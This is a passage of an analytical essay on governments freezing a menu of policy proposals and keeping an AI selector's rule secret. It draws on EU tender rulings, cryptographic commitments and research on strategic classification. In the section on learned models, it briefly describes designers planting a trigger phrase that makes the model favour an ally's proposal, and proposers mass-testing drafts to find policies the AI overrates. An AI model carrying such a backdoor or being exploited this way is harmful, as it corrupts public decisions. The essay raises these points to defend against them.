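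## Fixing the selection rule before anyone reads the proposals

Freezing the list stops proposers from tailoring their policies to the selection rule. But if officials write the rule after reading the proposals, they can still choose one that makes a particular proposal win, which reduces the AI's choice to a formality.

The housing proposals scored earlier show how little this takes. The estate on the edge of the city scored 95 for cheapness and 40 for access to jobs, the central blocks scored 60 and 85, and the compromise scored 75 on both. Suppose the highest weighted total wins, and let w be the weight on cheapness. The totals are then

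- estate: 40 + 55w
- central blocks: 85 − 25w
- compromise: 75

The central blocks win if w is below 40 per cent, the compromise wins if it is between 40 and about 64 per cent, and the estate wins if it is higher. An official who has read all three can make any of them win with a weight that looks reasonable, such as 30, 50 or 70 per cent. Changing the weights can't make a proposal win if another one beats it on every criterion, but an official could make it win by adding a criterion on which it does well, such as the reuse of empty offices.

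A freeze therefore also requires officials to fix the rule before anyone reads the proposals. Holliday and Pacuit set the same condition for a hiring committee chair who keeps the voting method secret. A chair who has already seen the votes could pick whichever method elects their favourite.

Officials could fix the selection rule before they call for proposals, or they could keep the submissions sealed and write the rule after the deadline, before opening them. If they write it before the call, they have to keep it secret while proposers are writing, and anyone who has seen it can leak it. If they wait, there is no rule to leak before the deadline, but a lobbyist can tell an official what a sealed proposal says.

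Officials who fix the rule early can still write it to favour someone, because they can often guess who will submit what. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) discuss a corrupt tax authority that wants to audit particular people. It could guess what their tax returns will contain and write its audit policy to match. They recommend that authorities commit to a policy far in advance of any decision, which makes such guesses harder.

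### Whom a fixed rule binds

Precommitment means binding oneself now so that one cannot choose differently later. The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song, which lured sailors to their deaths. He put wax in his rowers' ears and had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

Many writers have seen constitutions as a similar device that protects a people from its own tendency to make unwise decisions. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* traces the comparison back to Spinoza, who wrote that a king follows Ulysses's example when he tells his judges to enforce the law even against his own later commands.

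The political theorist Jon Elster helped popularise the idea in a 1979 book but later came to doubt it. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He also warns that treating a collective as one large individual can be very misleading.

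A freeze on its own fits Seip's remark well. It binds the proposers, who can't see the rule while they write and can't amend their policies once they have seen it. They are much like the rowers, except that they can decline to take part. The selector may choose only from the menu and only by the rule, but other people imposed those restrictions. The officials who design the process remain free to do as they like.

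Only the second restriction binds the officials. It counts as precommitment only if they adopt it themselves, but it works just as well if a parliament imposes it on a ministry. It may even work better that way, because officials who want to influence the result have little reason to restrict themselves. If Seip is roughly right, many governments would happily adopt the freeze and leave out the restriction on themselves.

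Fixing the rule can also bind other people. A minister who expects to lose an election could seal a selection rule shortly before the vote and leave the next government to apply it. A government that can fix a rule can usually abandon it too. If officials dislike the winning policy, they can cancel the call and start another with a rule that suits them better. A law could make this more embarrassing by requiring them to publish the winner before they cancel.

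### What European tender law allows

Public buyers face the same temptation when they award contracts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled several times on rules that buyers wrote or changed late. These cases involve firms bidding for work, so they are only analogous to a call for policies.

In *Lianakis & Ors* (2008), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Greek municipality of Alexandroupolis had sought bids for a land register and town plan. Its notice listed three criteria in order of priority, which were the experts' experience, the firm's staff and equipment, and its ability to finish on time. The award committee set the weights at 60, 20 and 20 per cent, and decided how to score each criterion, only after thirteen consultancies had responded. For experience, it gave no points for past projects worth up to €500,000 and the full 60 for those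 worth over €12 million. For staff, it gave 2 points to a team of up to five people and 20 to a team of more than 45.

The winning consortium scored 78, and its closest rivals scored 72 and 70. Both rivals went to court, arguing that the consortium had won because of the late weights and scoring scales. The Court ruled that a buyer can't apply weights or sub-criteria that it hasn't told bidders about, because bidders must know everything that will count, and how much, when they prepare their tenders. It also ruled against the three criteria themselves because they measured the bidders' ability to do the work rather than the merits of their offers.

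*European Commission v Ireland* (2010) concerned a selection rule that was only partly fixed before the bids arrived. In 2006, Ireland's justice department invited bids for interpreting and translation in asylum cases. It published seven criteria without weights and stated that they were in no particular order. Twelve companies bid. On the closing date, the department gave its evaluation committee a list of weights. Four days later, a committee member who had looked at some of the bids suggested changing the weights. The committee then cut the weight on qualifications and experience from 30 to 25 per cent and raised the weight on the suitability of the proposed arrangements from 10 to 15 per cent.

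The Court accepted the undisclosed weights because the duty to publish weights didn't cover this type of service and there was no evidence that the department had set them after opening the envelopes. But it held that changing the weights after a first look at the bids was unlawful. Ireland argued that the change was small, and a bid that scored 90 for its arrangements and 50 for qualifications would have gained only 2 points from it. Ireland also argued that the same company would have won anyway. The Court considered both arguments irrelevant, because when the committee made the change, nobody could rule out that it might put a bidder at a disadvantage.

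The third case, *TNS Dimarso* (2016), was about how much detail a buyer must give when describing its method. The Flemish Region in Belgium wanted a large housing survey, and its call for bids gave quality and price 50 points each. The committee graded the quality of each bid as high, satisfactory or low, and then compared prices. Three of the four bidders got "high", so the cheapest of these, Ipsos Belgium, won. Dimarso came third and complained that nobody had told bidders about the three grades.

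The Court held that a buyer doesn't have to publish its evaluation method, the way it turns bids into scores. In principle, however, the buyer must fix this method before it opens the bids, to avoid any risk of favouritism, unless it can show that this wasn't possible. The method also mustn't change the published criteria or their weights. The Court suspected that the three grades had done so by making price decisive among bids with the same grade, but it left the decision to the Belgian court.

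The undisclosed method can matter a great deal. The Belgian court had pointed out that there are several ways to score prices. One gives the lowest price 100 points and scores the others in proportion to it. Another gives the lowest price 100 and the highest 0, and places the rest on a straight line between them. Applied to the basic prices in this case, they give:

| Bidder | Price | Proportional score | Straight-line score |
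|---|---|---|---|
| New Information & Data | €842,608 | 100 | 100 |
| Ipsos Belgium | €913,570 | 92 | 51 |
| Significant GfK | €975,520 | 86 | 8 |
| TNS Dimarso | €987,360 | 85 | 0 |

With price and quality weighted equally, Dimarso would have needed to outscore Ipsos on quality by about 7 points to tie under the proportional method, and by about 51 points under the straight-line method. A committee that had already read the bids could choose the method that favored the bidder it preferred.

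These judgments interpret directives from 1992 and 2004. The 2014 directive that replaced them kept the duty to publish criteria and weights. Its wording on weights is close to the 2004 wording, so the ruling on evaluation methods probably still applies. The 2014 directive also extends the full rules to more kinds of services, so fewer buyers now have the freedom that Ireland had.

A full freeze would break these rules, since it hides the criteria and weights until after the deadline. Hiding only the weights would normally break them too. Before *Lianakis*, the Court had let a buyer set weights for sub-criteria shortly before opening the tenders, but only if knowing the weights would not have affected how bidders prepared them. A freeze could never meet that condition, because its purpose is to keep the rule from affecting what people write.

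The publication rules are meant to ensure equal treatment, particularly for firms from other member states. A local firm that has worked with a town hall for years may know what its officials value, while a foreign firm has to rely on the documents. Similarly, with a menu of proposals, a trade association that employs former ministry staff will guess a hidden selection rule better than a tenants' group will, so freezing the menu before anyone is told the rule still gives the association an advantage.

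Tender law also assumes that the buyer knows what it wants and that bidders should adapt to it. A government that asks for housing policies may want to find out what people think it should do, and then it is less welcome for them to adapt their proposals to what the government wants. If the call doesn't lead to a contract, procurement law may not apply at all. If the winning policy requires building work, the government could choose the policy under a freeze and then hold an ordinary tender for the work, with published criteria.

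### Publishing a fingerprint of a secret rule

If officials fix a rule in secret, the public needs some way to check later that they didn't change it. They could leave a sealed copy with a judge, but then everyone has to trust the judge. A cryptographic commitment does the same job without a trusted person. It is a short code, calculated from a digital file, that works like a fingerprint of the file. Kroll and colleagues explain how an authority can use one, and their method fits a freeze as follows:

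1. Officials write the complete selection rule and save it as a file.
2. A computer combines the file with a long random number, called the opening key, and calculates the fingerprint.
3. The government publishes the fingerprint somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or an official gazette, and keeps the file and the key secret.
4. Proposers submit their policies and the menu closes.
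5. The government publishes the file and the key.
6. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the published fingerprint.

The method requires that nobody can work out the file from the fingerprint or feasibly find a different file and key that produce the same fingerprint. If officials changed a single weight after reading the proposals, the fingerprints wouldn't match.

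The opening key prevents proposers from working out the rule from its fingerprint. Suppose they knew that the rule was a standard document with three blanks for weights, in whole percentages that add up to 100. There are only 5,151 ways to fill in the blanks, so without a key, a proposer could calculate the fingerprint of each version and see which one matched. With a long random key mixed in, they would also have to guess the key.

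A commitment doesn't force officials to open it. They might have sealed a meaningless file, or lose the key on purpose if the rule proves embarrassing. Everyone would then know something was wrong, but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish this and assume the worst about the missing file. Officials could also publish fingerprints of ten different rules and later open the one they like best, so the law would have to allow only one fingerprint per call for proposals.

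If the selector is a quantilizer, the random draw also needs protection. In the earlier example, each proposal in the top 100 had a 1 per cent chance, so officials who could secretly repeat the draw would need about 100 attempts on average to get their favourite, and a computer could make those in moments. In one real case, an employee of an American lottery association went to prison after installing software on the computer that controlled a draw and using what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

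Kroll and colleagues recommend deriving every random choice from a single starting number, the seed, that no interested party controls. The government could draw the seed in public with a lottery machine after the list closes, or it could combine a number it committed to beforehand with numbers from the proposers, which makes the result unpredictable as long as at least one of them chose at random. The government also has to fix the order of the proposals in advance, because reordering them could change which one the seed selects.

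A related tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove a fact about a secret file without revealing the file. While the call is still open, a government could use one to prove that its sealed rule ignores the proposer's name, or that no proposal's score would change if a different organisation had submitted it. This could reassure small groups deciding whether to take part, though proposers would also learn something about the rule from each fact the government proves.

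Other researchers have designed systems in which the rule can stay secret permanently. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) work through examples in which a designer commits to a hidden mechanism and then proves they ran it properly. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes records that the public can audit and nobody can backdate, for cases where the government's rules on access to encrypted data are secret. A freeze needs less than this, because the government publishes the rule at the end.

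### What a fingerprint can't prove about a learned model

These checks work best if the rule is a formula people can read. If the selector is a machine-learning model, its rule comes from training on data, sometimes in ways no human can explain. Kroll and colleagues point out that the source code of such a system shows the learning method but not the rule the system learned. A government that sealed its source code, or a list of criteria in plain English, would therefore leave most of the real selection rule unsealed.

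To fix the rule, the government would have to seal the trained model, the instructions it receives, and every setting that affects its output. Some systems update themselves after every decision, so the model would have to stop learning while it read the proposals. It could search the internet only if the government recorded everything it found, because otherwise nobody could repeat the selection and get the same result. If a company runs the model on its own computers, the government may not have a copy to seal.

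A matching fingerprint proves that the model is the same one as before, but not that it applies the criteria the government announces. For example, officials might publish a rule that assigns 60 per cent of the weight to access to jobs, while the model gives more weight to how confidently a proposal is written.

The fingerprint also can't prove that the designers were honest when they built the model. They could train it to favour proposals that contain an unusual phrase and tell an ally to include it. Officials would still have fixed the rule before anyone submitted a proposal, and the fingerprint would still match. Once the government published the model, people could look for such tricks by changing the wording of proposals and watching the scores, but they might not think of the right phrase.

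Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show how a developer trained a model. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute described an early system that handled only logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and required heavy computation that its makers wanted to reduce. Better systems would still prove only that the developer followed a stated procedure. Kroll and colleagues likewise warn that proving an authority applied one rule consistently doesn't guarantee that the rule is good policy. They add that their techniques can be extended to check some substantive requirements, such as that a lender's rule doesn't use race.

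### Secrecy that protects the people who write the rule

Officials who say they need secrecy to prevent gaming may have other reasons for wanting it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats the people who design or buy decision systems as the public's agents, with interests that can differ from the public's. These agents may put too little effort into a system, or build their own biases into it, because outsiders can't easily tell. They will probably then exaggerate the risk of gaming to avoid scrutiny. New York City, for example, does not tell families how its algorithm for assigning school places works, and officials defend this partly by saying that parents would game it.

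The problem remains when an AI makes the decision. Amazon developed a tool to screen job applicants, hoping to make hiring more neutral. But it trained the tool on its own past hiring data, and the tool disadvantaged women. The bias had moved from individual hiring decisions to the design of the system. Similarly, letting an AI choose a housing policy shifts power from the minister who would have chosen to the people who write the selection rule.

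Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure seriously increases gaming only when four conditions hold. The measure must be an imperfect guide to what the decision-maker wants, people must be able to change the features it measures, the change must be worth making, and it must raise the score without equally improving what the score stands for. Policy proposals can easily meet all four, as the charity's cheap complexes did. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for a menu than for most of the systems they discuss. They also accept that a secret rule is sometimes the best option.

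Under a freeze, the secrecy is also temporary. This is a weaker defence than it seems if the selector applies the rule minutes after the government announces it, because the policy may be in force before anyone finds a fault in the rule. The government could allow a month for objections, but by then everyone can work out who will win, so most objections will come from people who expect to lose. A court that upheld an objection would have to cancel the call, since amending the rule then would repeat Ireland's mistake.

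An independent reviewer could instead read the rule while it is still secret. Cofone and Strandburg suggest outside auditors, expert agencies or a judge in a closed hearing. They also propose phased disclosure, in which early signs of trouble trigger demands for more detail. They admit that these intermediaries can have interests of their own, and advise paying attention to who funds the auditors. In a freeze, each person who reads the rule might also leak it. A small panel that starts work shortly before the deadline would limit that risk.

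Their main proposal is to publish a system's error profile, which records how often it makes each kind of mistake and for whom. A single average can be misleading because, in their example, a system that is right 90 per cent of the time overall could be right 97 per cent of the time for one group and only 65 per cent for another. A selector might show a similar gap between proposals from large organisations and those from small charities, perhaps because it rewards professional writing. Officials could check for this by running the selector on old proposals that experts have already assessed.

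Cofone and Strandburg believe that publishing error profiles creates no risk of gaming. That seems too confident for a list of policy proposals, because proposers can easily rewrite their policies. If the profile showed that the selector tends to overrate large estates, proposers would submit large estates. The government could give the profile to the auditors while the call for proposals is open and publish it when it publishes the rule.

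### Whether proposers have agreed to this

Proposers might also object that the government is using their work in a way they never accepted. Whether they have a point depends on what they knew. An organisation that answers a call stating that an AI will choose, by a rule to be announced on a set date, has agreed to an uncertain process, much as a student agrees to sit an exam without seeing the questions. The government has withheld something but hasn't lied. It would be lying if it said a human panel would decide, or hinted at false criteria to mislead people. If the government instead builds the list from old manifestos and reports, it tells no lie, but the writers haven't agreed to anything.

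Holliday and Pacuit think that committee members may well endorse uncertainty about the voting method if they consider each possible method reasonable and want less strategic voting. They find such an endorsement less plausible in a democratic political election. A call for policies falls between the two, since relatively few organisations take part but the result affects everyone. A government could meet their condition by publishing a list of the rules it might use and inviting objections before the call opens. However, proposers could then look for a policy that does fairly well under every rule on the list.

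They also point out that the organiser can reveal the method after the vote and use it to explain the result. Losing proposers may find this easier to accept than being told they lost a lottery. The organiser can only partly explain a random selection, and may be unable to explain a learned model's scores at all.

A right to withdraw would make consent more meaningful, but it has to end before the government announces the rule. Otherwise, a group with two proposals on the list could work out which would win and withdraw that one if it preferred the other. The call for proposals should also state what will happen to the proposals that lose. A charity might want its housing scheme considered but not want a ministry to borrow half of it or a company to train a model on it.

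## The case for announcing the rule instead

A government that worries about gaming could publish a selection rule that holds up when people try to exploit it. The main advantage is that proposers who know what the government wants can try to provide it. Officials also couldn't use secrecy to hide their own mistakes. Gaming can be reduced without secrecy. When neighbours in Amravati ranked each other, small payments for honesty corrected most of the distortion.

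### Standards that change what people propose

A competition authority decides whether two firms may merge, but the firms choose which merger to propose. The economist Bruce Lyons argued that even an authority that cares about profits as well as prices may therefore do better by approving only mergers that benefit consumers, because firms will then look for mergers that do.

Mark Armstrong and John Vickers studied a more general version of the problem, known as delegated choice. One party looks for projects, and another approves or rejects them without seeing the alternatives. Armstrong and Vickers showed that the approving party can gain by committing in advance to reject some projects that would do a little good.

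Suppose a developer can submit either project A, which is worth 1 to the public and 9 to the developer, or project B, which is worth 5 to each. If the government accepts any project that benefits the public, the developer submits A. If the government announces that it will accept only projects worth at least 4 to the public, A would be rejected, so the developer submits B and the public gets 5 instead of 1. As with the builders' subsidy, the honest proposal (A) is worse for the public than the strategic one (B).

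A secret minimum of 4 would work less reliably. Suppose the developer believes there is a probability s that the government has set a minimum that A fails and B passes. Submitting A is then worth 9 × (1 − s) to the developer and submitting B is worth 5, so the developer submits A whenever s is below 4/9, or about 44 per cent. The government would then reject A and get nothing from this developer.

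An announced minimum also has drawbacks. Some developers may have only A to offer, in which case the public loses the 1 that A would have brought. If a developer has B available with probability r, the minimum brings the public 5r on average. Accepting any project brings at least 1, so the minimum is worth having only if r is above 20 per cent. Developers who know the minimum have no reason to exceed it. If a project C were worth 4 to the public and 6 to the developer, the developer would submit C instead of B.

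A single minimum for everyone may not be the best standard either. Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston modelled a firm that can merge with one of several rivals, and concluded that the competition authority should demand more from mergers with larger partners, because firms tend to prefer these mergers even when a smaller one would do more for consumers.

Merger authorities usually consider one proposal at a time, while a selector compares a whole menu, so competition between proposers can replace a minimum. If the government announces that the project worth most to the public will win, and the developer expects a rival project worth 3, A would lose to it and B would win.

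All this assumes that the government can tell what a project is worth once it sees it. If the developer could make A look worth 4 to the public at a cost of less than 4, it would end up with more than 5 and would prefer the disguised A to B.

### Setting the bar for people who will adjust

Strategic classification is the study of rules for judging people who change what they submit in response to the rule. Podimata (2025) describes the basic model in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field. A decision-maker announces a rule, and people then change what they submit if they would gain more than they lose by doing so. The decision-maker looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has adjusted.

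A hypothetical bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and those whose unadjusted score is 50 or more are good risks. Any applicant can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming a better risk, and considers a loan worth that effort. If the bank sets the bar at 50, everyone who starts at 40 or above gets a loan. If it announces a bar of 60, only those who start at 50 or above can reach it, so the bank lends to all the good risks and no others. The drawback is that good risks who start between 50 and 60 have to make an effort to get a loan they already deserve.

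Now suppose the bank keeps the bar of 60 secret. If applicants think it is 59, everyone who starts between 50 and 60 fails, because those below 59 raise their scores only to 59 and the rest stay where they are. If applicants think it is 61, only those who start between 50 and 51 lose out, because they give up. With starting scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the bank misjudges 10 per cent of applicants when they guess one point too low and 1 per cent when they guess one point too high.

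*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people respond to their guess at a secret rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the same rule after the decision-maker publishes it. When the difference is positive, publishing the rule makes decisions more accurate. In the bank's case, the difference is 10 percentage points if applicants guess too low and 1 point if they guess too high.

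They also proved a condition that guarantees a positive price. Let e be the error rate of the published rule, and d the share of people whose result changes because they guess wrong. Some of these changes may happen to correct a mistake, but no more than e of them can, because the published rule makes only that many mistakes. The rest, at least d − e, are new mistakes. The price of opacity is new mistakes minus corrections, so

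price ≥ (d − e) − e = d − 2e.

If the published rule is wrong about 5 per cent of people and bad guesses change the result for 15 per cent, secrecy adds at least 5 percentage points of error. Secrecy can reduce error when the share of people whose result changes because of bad guesses is less than twice the share the published rule is wrong about.

To estimate how much accuracy is lost by hiding the rule in a realistic case, Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending website. They simulated applicants who could change six details, such as how much they asked to borrow and how much of their card limit they had used. An ordinary rule was right 84 per cent of the time on unaltered data, and a gaming-resistant rule was about as accurate when the simulated applicants knew it. When applicants had to infer the gaming-resistant rule from a few earlier decisions,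 its accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points, and it was still about 4 points lower when they had 4,096 decisions to learn from.

Secrecy hurt qualified applicants most. When applicants had few examples to learn from, about half of the qualified people whom the published rule would have approved were turned down. Applicants with few contacts on the site's social network had fewer examples. One simulated applicant, most of whose contacts had failed to get loans, would have been approved with the original details but changed them and was turned down.

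These results weaken the case for a freeze less than they seem to. The lender in the study raises its bar because it expects gaming, and hides it from the people who need to reach it. A government that freezes the menu could leave the bar where it would be for honest proposals. In the bank example, a secret bar of 50 produces no mistakes if nobody adjusts. But if applicants guess that the bar is 50, everyone who starts between 40 and 50 gets through. Secrecy with a low bar therefore works only if people guess badly or don't try.

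### Rules that make people do better work

Publishing a rule can also improve the things it measures. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that wants to hire talented applicants and looks at two features. One, such as education, makes people more productive, and talented applicants can improve it more easily. The other only correlates with talent, and anyone who knows about it can fake it with almost no effort.

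While the second feature is secret, talented applicants stand out on it without trying, so they put less into their education. Once the firm publishes it, everyone fakes it, so it no longer sets talented applicants apart. They then have to invest more in education to stand out. If education is much easier for them, only they invest, and the firm can tell who they are. If it is only slightly easier, less talented applicants invest too, and the firm hires both groups. The firm still gains if education raises productivity enough.

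Suppose a housing selector favours proposals with letters of support, because good schemes have tended to have them. If the government announces this, every proposer will collect letters, so those with good schemes will have to compete on the schemes themselves, perhaps by finding a cheaper way to build. But the applicants in this model know from the start that education counts, and the secret concerns only the feature that is easy to fake. The model therefore supports announcing the criteria that matter, but doesn't test a freeze that hides all of them.

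Wang and colleagues also found that in most cases where the firm prefers to publish its rule, applicants would prefer secrecy, because competing on education costs them more. For a small charity submitting a proposal, the equivalent of that education might be an engineering study it can't afford.

### Phone habits in Nairobi

A field experiment in Kenya provides the most direct comparison of secret and published rules with real people. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Kenyan lenders use similar data to decide who gets a loan, but financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to the app's predictions about them.

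The experiment had three parts:

1. The app recorded people's normal habits, and the researchers worked out which habits predicted traits such as income and intelligence.
2. The researchers paid people to change one habit at a time, for instance 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each habit.
3. The researchers offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that a person had a certain trait, such as a high income. Some people saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. Others learned only which trait the app was looking for.

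In the third part, the app used either a standard rule, which assumed that people would behave as usual, or a gaming-resistant one, which allowed for the changes they would make. The gaming-resistant rule comes from a simple model. If a rule pays β for each extra call or text, and changing a habit by an amount x costs a person ½cx², the most profitable change is

x = β / c.

The researchers estimated c at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, with β in cents. The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made, so the model predicts about 11 fewer texts a week but only 1.3 more calls. The gaming-resistant rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, which lowers the predicted change to about three texts.

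The table gives the typical error in dollars for all the traits together. The error is the gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known their real traits.

| | Secret rule | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Gaming-resistant rule | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23 per cent. Publishing the gaming-resistant rule gave an error 9.3 per cent higher than the secret standard rule's, or 11 per cent higher than when the gaming-resistant rule was secret. The July 2023 revision of an earlier paper on the experiment, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018), put the losses from publishing the two rules at 17 and 6 per cent. The online appendix to the 2026 version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives the same dollar figures as the table.

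A good published rule therefore removed more than half the loss of accuracy caused by publishing, but keeping the rule secret was still more accurate. Across all the rules, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in habits among people who didn't know the formula went in the opposite direction from the one the rule rewarded, compared with 26 per cent among people who saw it. Most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but the pattern supports the idea that people struggle to tailor their behaviour to a rule they can't see.

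In the 2026 appendix, secrecy shows no advantage among people whom the researchers had never paid to change any of the habits in the rule they faced. The standard rule had an error of $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when published, and the gaming-resistant rule had an error of $4.41 when secret and $4.11 when published. The figures for the secret rules are imprecise, so this isn't strong evidence that publishing is better, but it makes the overall advantage of secrecy less certain.

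There are also reasons to be careful with the 23 per cent. The researchers chose traits partly because the two kinds of rule treated them differently, which probably made gaming look more damaging than it would be for a typical trait. Phone habits also explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, so much of the error in the table has nothing to do with gaming.

A gaming-resistant rule can lose accuracy if the most informative measures are the easiest to fake. In one of the researchers' simulations, a standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 when people behaved naturally and about 4,200 once they responded to it. The gaming-resistant rule had an error of 6.86 after people responded. If secrecy had kept everyone behaving naturally, the standard rule would have been far more accurate than the gaming-resistant one. A freeze could therefore let the selector give full weight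 to measures such as cost per home, but this helps only if proposers don't adjust.

### What an announced rule requires

A government that announces its rule needs criteria close to what it wants, because it will get more of whatever it rewards. Podimata, like Cofone and Strandburg, distinguishes gaming from real improvement. If a selector rewards homes near public transport, one proposer might move an estate closer to a station and another might describe an hourly bus as a transport link. Both changes raise the score, but only moving the estate improves the policy.

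A rule that rewards only improvement has to distinguish features that cause good results from those that merely accompany them. According to Podimata, research by Miller and colleagues shows that designing such a rule is equivalent to working out the causes. This is hard even for loans, where a bank eventually learns who repaid. It is harder for housing policies, because nobody finds out what the rejected ones would have done, and the chosen one may take ten years to show its effects.

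The government also needs to know how proposers will respond. Most of the theory assumes the decision-maker knows how much people gain from a good result and how burdensome it is for them to change their details. Podimata reports that a rule based on a single estimate of that burden has no useful guarantee if the estimate is wrong, though a decision-maker can instead prepare for the worst case within a range of estimates. Standard methods can also fail when people don't respond in the perfectly calculated way the theory assumes.

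Even a rough idea of how easily people can game each criterion may help. The Kenyan researchers asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to predict how much phone owners would change their habits for money. Their answers correlated only loosely with the experimental estimates (0.30). But in simulations, a rule built on these answers predicted income much better than the standard rule, though it made almost no difference for intelligence. A government might likewise ask planners which criteria are easy to fake. They could probably say that a signed agreement to buy the land is much harder to produce than letters of support.

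Policies are harder to handle than phone habits, though. The researchers could list the habits in advance, pay people to change them one at a time and limit each rule to three habits. A policy has no fixed list of features, and a proposer who learns the criteria can invent a kind of scheme that nobody has costed. The researchers also knew their participants' incomes from a survey, so they could measure how far off each rule was, whereas a government has no record of what each policy is worth.

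The problem is worse if the AI's values are in doubt, because the announced criteria may not describe what the AI rewards. Suppose it scores project A at 4.5 for public benefit when the true figure is 1. Announcing a minimum of 4 then no longer pushes the developer towards B. A developer who can test projects on the AI will find that A passes and will submit it.

Publishing the AI itself would let proposers search for policies that it badly overrates. If it badly overrates one policy in 10,000, a closed list of 100 honest proposals has about a 1 per cent chance of containing one. A proposer who runs the AI on 10,000 machine-written drafts has a 63 per cent chance of finding one.

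Publishing the rule lets more people look for its errors. A government could release a draft, pay people to find absurd policies that score well, and correct the rule before it calls for proposals. This would catch the obvious errors, but a company that finds a subtle one may earn more by exploiting it in its own proposal than by reporting it.

### Publishing part of the rule

Podimata describes a 2024 model by Cohen and colleagues in which people have the same beliefs about what the rule might be, and the decision-maker gradually releases information about it. If the decision-maker chooses the information carefully, qualified people learn enough to pass without unqualified people learning enough to game the rule.

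Another approach is to publish a set of possible rules and choose one at random, as the employer does with pay schedules in Ederer and colleagues' model. Braverman and Garg showed that the most accurate rule may have to include some randomness. Podimata, who summarises their work, warns that using such a rule can cause legal problems.

The government could announce the requirements that are hard to fake and withhold the rest of the rule until the menu of policies closes. Its call for proposals might require every scheme to add homes that nobody would otherwise build and to have a site whose owner has agreed to sell. It would withhold the weights for low cost and access to jobs. In the earlier example, if someone can check the public benefit, announcing the minimum of 4 is enough to make the developer drop A, whatever the secret part of the rule contains.

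The division would rarely be this clear. Builders have an incentive to exaggerate how many homes a scheme would add beyond those that would be built anyway, and officials might need months to check their claims. Requiring an agreement with the landowner would be easier to enforce, but it would exclude a tenants' group with a good idea and no money to secure a site.

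## Frozen options and changing circumstances

A government that withholds all or part of its selection rule has to stop proposers from amending their policies once they learn what was withheld. This also stops them from correcting a policy when interest rates rise or a chosen site floods. Staleness is the value a proposal loses when circumstances change after it is written.

A freeze doesn't have to last long. The government could announce the rule the day after the menu closes, and the selector could choose within minutes, so the proposals would have little time to become outdated. Outdated proposals are a bigger problem if experts spend a year checking them first, or if the selector returns to the same menu whenever it needs a new policy. Governments have a reason to reuse an old menu, because proposers who answer a second call for proposals will already have seen the rule in use.

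### Why proposals go out of date

Suppose a proposal for 500 flats is worth 80 points out of 100 on the day the menu closes. A year later, higher interest rates have made the flats more expensive to build, and the proposal is worth 72. Residents' values can also change. If a hot summer then makes them care more about parks and less about low rents, the same flats might be worth only 68 to them, even though costs have stopped rising.

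Better ideas can also appear after the list closes. Suppose a firm works out how to build flats in a factory, and a policy based on its method would be worth 75. The old proposal is still worth 68, but a government that can't add the new policy to the list gives up 7 points.

Sometimes the author could have known more by waiting. If the housing office publishes figures a month after the deadline showing that most people on the waiting list live alone, a proposal for family flats was never worth as much as its author thought. The circumstances have not changed, and a deadline one month later would have prevented the mistake.

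Changing values and new ideas need different remedies. Officials could respond to a change in values by changing only the weights, but once they have read the proposals, they could choose weights that make a particular one win. To prevent this, they would have to specify in the original rule how the weights will change, for example in line with an annual survey of residents. New ideas require adding proposals to the list.

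### Commitment and flexibility

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) presents an economic model of a similar problem in saving. A person must divide a fixed sum between spending now and saving for later. They expect to be tempted to spend too much, so they would like to limit their choices in advance. But before they spend, they will also learn how much they need the money now, which nobody else can check. It would be best to fix the split in advance if they faced temptation but learned nothing new, and to keep every option open if they learned something but faced no temptation.

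Let c be the amount they spend now, k the amount they save, and θ the strength of their present need. U and W measure how much satisfaction they get from money now and later. In advance, they want to maximise

θU(c) + W(k),

but when the time comes, they maximise

θU(c) + βW(k),

where β is less than 1 if they are tempted. The smaller β is, the stronger the temptation.

Amador and colleagues concluded that the best limit always includes a minimum level of savings. A tempted person may want to spend more than even the greatest possible need would justify, and allowing that much spending has no benefit. If the possible needs follow a suitable distribution, as many standard ones do, no other restriction is needed.

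They apply the same mathematics to citizens who set a spending limit for a government that overvalues public services. Suppose, for illustration, that U and W are logarithms and that the need for services, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Citizens want a share θ/(θ + 1) of the country's resources to go to public services, but the government wants θ/(θ + β). The best cap starts to bind at the need θ* that satisfies

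θ*/β = the average of all needs above θ*.

If β is 0.8, θ* is 1, because 1/0.8 equals 1.25, the average of the needs between 1 and 1.5. The cap is then about 56 per cent of resources, and the government reaches it half the time. When the need is 1.5, citizens would like to spend 60 per cent, so the cap sometimes blocks spending they want. If β is 0.5, the cap falls to 50 per cent and binds at every level of need, so the government has no discretion.

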